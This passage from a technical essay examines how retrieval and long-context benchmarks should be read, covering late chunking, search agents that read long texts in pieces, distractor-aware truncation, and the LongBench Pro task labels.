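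The matched comparison also changes how to interpret late chunking's worst result, a drop from 61.7 to 40.0 on questions about COVID-19 research. The researchers suggest that these questions match technical terms in the right chunk, so context mostly adds noise. But after training, the model scored 56.0 with late chunking and 55.2 with separate chunks, so context did not hurt the trained model on these questions.

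A system can also add context before encoding. The researchers tested a method from Anthropic in which a language model writes a short description of each chunk's place in the document and adds it to the chunk. The system then encodes the chunks separately. It averages 72.4, close to the best result, but preparing a document takes about 120 times as long. This is an extreme case of the leaks described earlier, since the description contains information from other chunks.

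These results show that embeddings can use the rest of the document, but not that they represent complex relations between chunks. Adding the document's topic to every chunk may be enough to match "He became emperor in 1804" with a query about Napoleon.

*Beyond Chunk-Then-Embed* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later comparison, fits this explanation. It tested late chunking with four embedding models and six ways of dividing a text. The two tasks were to find the right document in a collection and to find the right passage in a book. The table shows the change in score from separate encoding to late chunking, averaged over the six ways of dividing.

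| Embedding model | Finding a document | Finding a passage in a book |
|---|---|---|
| Jina-v2 | +6.41% | −5.16% |
| Jina-v3 | +6.05% | −29.82% |
| Nomic | +2.78% | −53.17% |
| E5-large | +5.96% | −3.83% |

Zhou and colleagues suggest that late chunking makes the chunks of a book too similar, because each one carries the book's general themes. That would help a system find the book but not the passage. The score for finding passages rises in 3 of the 24 configurations, by up to 4.56 percent, although they write that it falls in all of them.

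Late chunking's gains in document retrieval also depend heavily on one splitting method. When a language model splits the text into single facts, late chunking improves the score by 16 to 27 percent. With the other five methods, the average gain is only 0.2 to 3.1 percent. Very short chunks lose the most context when encoded separately, so late chunking can help them most.

### Agents that read only parts of a long text

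Benchmarks for long inputs should be another hard test for reading in pieces, since the evidence may be spread over hundreds of pages. In *You don't need long context*, Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of using the same language models. In the baseline, the model received the full text in its prompt. In the other condition, it worked as an agent, using simple commands to search the text for words and open short excerpts. When its conversation reached a limit, the model wrote notes on its plan and findings, then continued in a new conversation that contained only the task and the notes.

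The table gives results for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT 5.6 Sol. The agents' conversations could reach at most 16,000 tokens, or 48,000 on Needle in a Haystack.

| Benchmark | Opus, full text | Opus, agent | GPT, full text | GPT, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongBench v2 | 68.0 | 67.6 | 70.8 | 72.6 |
| LOONG | 70.1 | 79.3 | 79.3 | 82.7 |
| AA-LCR | 65.0 | 84.0 | 82.0 | 83.0 |
| Needle in a Haystack | 60.0 | 100.0 | 80.0 | 100.0 |
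| RULER | 62.5 | 95.7 | 65.5 | 96.4 |
| Counting-Stars, all numbers right | 65.1 | 81.2 | 76.6 | 81.2 |
| BABILong | 67.1 | 92.0 | 70.7 | 94.0 |

Opus scored from 0.4 points below the baseline to 40.0 points above it. GPT did better as an agent on all seven benchmarks.

However, the agents are not sentence-local models, because what an agent reads first determines what it reads next, and its notes carry facts from one conversation to another. An agent looking for the contract could search for "contract", learn that it is in the blue folder, and then search for "blue folder" to find Porto. The agents rarely wrote notes (the median was zero or one times on every benchmark), so most of the combining happened within a single conversation, where the model could attend to everything it had read so far. The results are good evidence that a model does not need the whole text at once, but they do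 not show that it can manage with only one piece.

The size of the advantage is also hard to interpret, because the baseline seems to have missed part of many texts. Opus can process at most 200,000 tokens, while the RULER texts had 256,000 or 500,000. On BABILong, with texts of 64,000 to 1 million tokens, the baseline used only about 130,000 tokens per question with either model. If the questions are spread evenly over the five lengths, reading the longest texts in full would alone have brought the average to 200,000.

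The agents could also reason at greater length. On LOONG, Opus wrote roughly 200 tokens per question as the baseline and 4,200 as an agent. The texts in AA-LCR average about 100,000 tokens, so length limits should matter less there. On that benchmark, the agent beat the baseline by 19 points with Opus but by only 1 with GPT.

A long input can reduce accuracy even when it fits and the model finds the evidence. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) inserted irrelevant text between the facts needed to solve a problem and the question. With inputs of 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B could still reproduce the problem exactly in 970 of 1,000 cases, but its accuracy fell by 24.2 percent. Scores also dropped when the filler was blank space, and even when a mask kept the model from attending to the filler. These were older models and the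 size of the effect varied, and Gemini improved on one set of math problems. Still, a model that reads a text in pieces can beat a full-text baseline simply because its inputs are shorter.

Belcak and colleagues' results on FRAMES, a set of multi-hop questions that require two to fifteen Wikipedia articles, better isolate the effect of the notes. Both versions of the agent searched for articles in the same way, but one kept its full history and the other had to replace it with notes. The notes lowered accuracy at all four length limits, by 1.3 to 3.7 points for Opus and 1.5 to 3.3 for GPT. Notes can thus replace most of the history on these questions with only a small loss of accuracy.

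### Removing text from long inputs

A drop in score after shortening a text may only mean that the cut removed the answer. Arjmandi (2026), in *Distractor-Aware Truncation*, compared two ways of cutting the same inputs to a quarter of their length: one removes the middle, and the other removes only text that contains no relevant facts. BABILong suits this test because it hides short statements about people, places and objects, such as who is in the kitchen, in the text of novels.

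| Model | Full text | Middle removed | Only irrelevant text removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.196 | 0.058 | 0.279 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.333 | 0.158 | 0.429 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.717 | 0.283 | 0.733 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.921 | 0.308 | 0.950 |

Removing the middle left the facts intact in fewer than 1 percent of the texts, which explains the large drops. When the facts stayed, the two weaker models improved and the other two hardly changed. Results were similar on GraphWalks, where a model has to follow links in a long list, but other tests had exceptions. When models had to recall one particular reply from a long conversation, Sonnet's score fell by 0.112 even though the cut had removed only irrelevant turns.

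BABILong's score thus depends on a few sentences. The model may still have to combine them, but it can find each one separately. Arjmandi located them with a fixed pattern built from four names, six places, three objects and a short list of verbs. A sentence-local filter could do the same, which helps explain why the search agents did so well.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models*, tried to remove this shortcut by hiding an invented biography among many other invented biographies, so the relevant sentences look like the rest. Models could often find the right biographies and still fail to use them together. Three of the 18 models scored above 85 percent on finding facts, but none scored above 66.5 percent on reasoning tasks such as calculating the age difference between two people.

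### Needing the whole text and needing interactions

*LongBench Pro* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) labels tasks by how much of the text they require. Its 1,500 questions, on documents of 8,000 to 256,000 tokens, cover 25 types of task. It labels 14 types "full", because a model has to integrate evidence from distant parts of the document, and 11 "partial", because a few nearby passages are enough. Language models drafted the questions, and human annotators checked whether each one fit its label. The models in the comparison scored 7.32 to 10.84 points lower on the full tasks than on the partial ones.

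Part of this difference may come from the tasks. In one pair, the full task is to give the proportions of all categories in a collection, and the partial task is to find the members of one category. The scoring rules also differ, so the two tasks differ in more than the amount of text.

A task can also require the whole text without requiring any cross-sentence interaction. One of the full tasks is to rank words by how often they occur, which a model can do by counting the words in each sentence separately and adding up the counts. Another is to find every spelling mistake, which a model can usually do by checking one sentence at a time. A third, finding passages that contradict each other, does require comparing passages, because either one may be unremarkable on its own.
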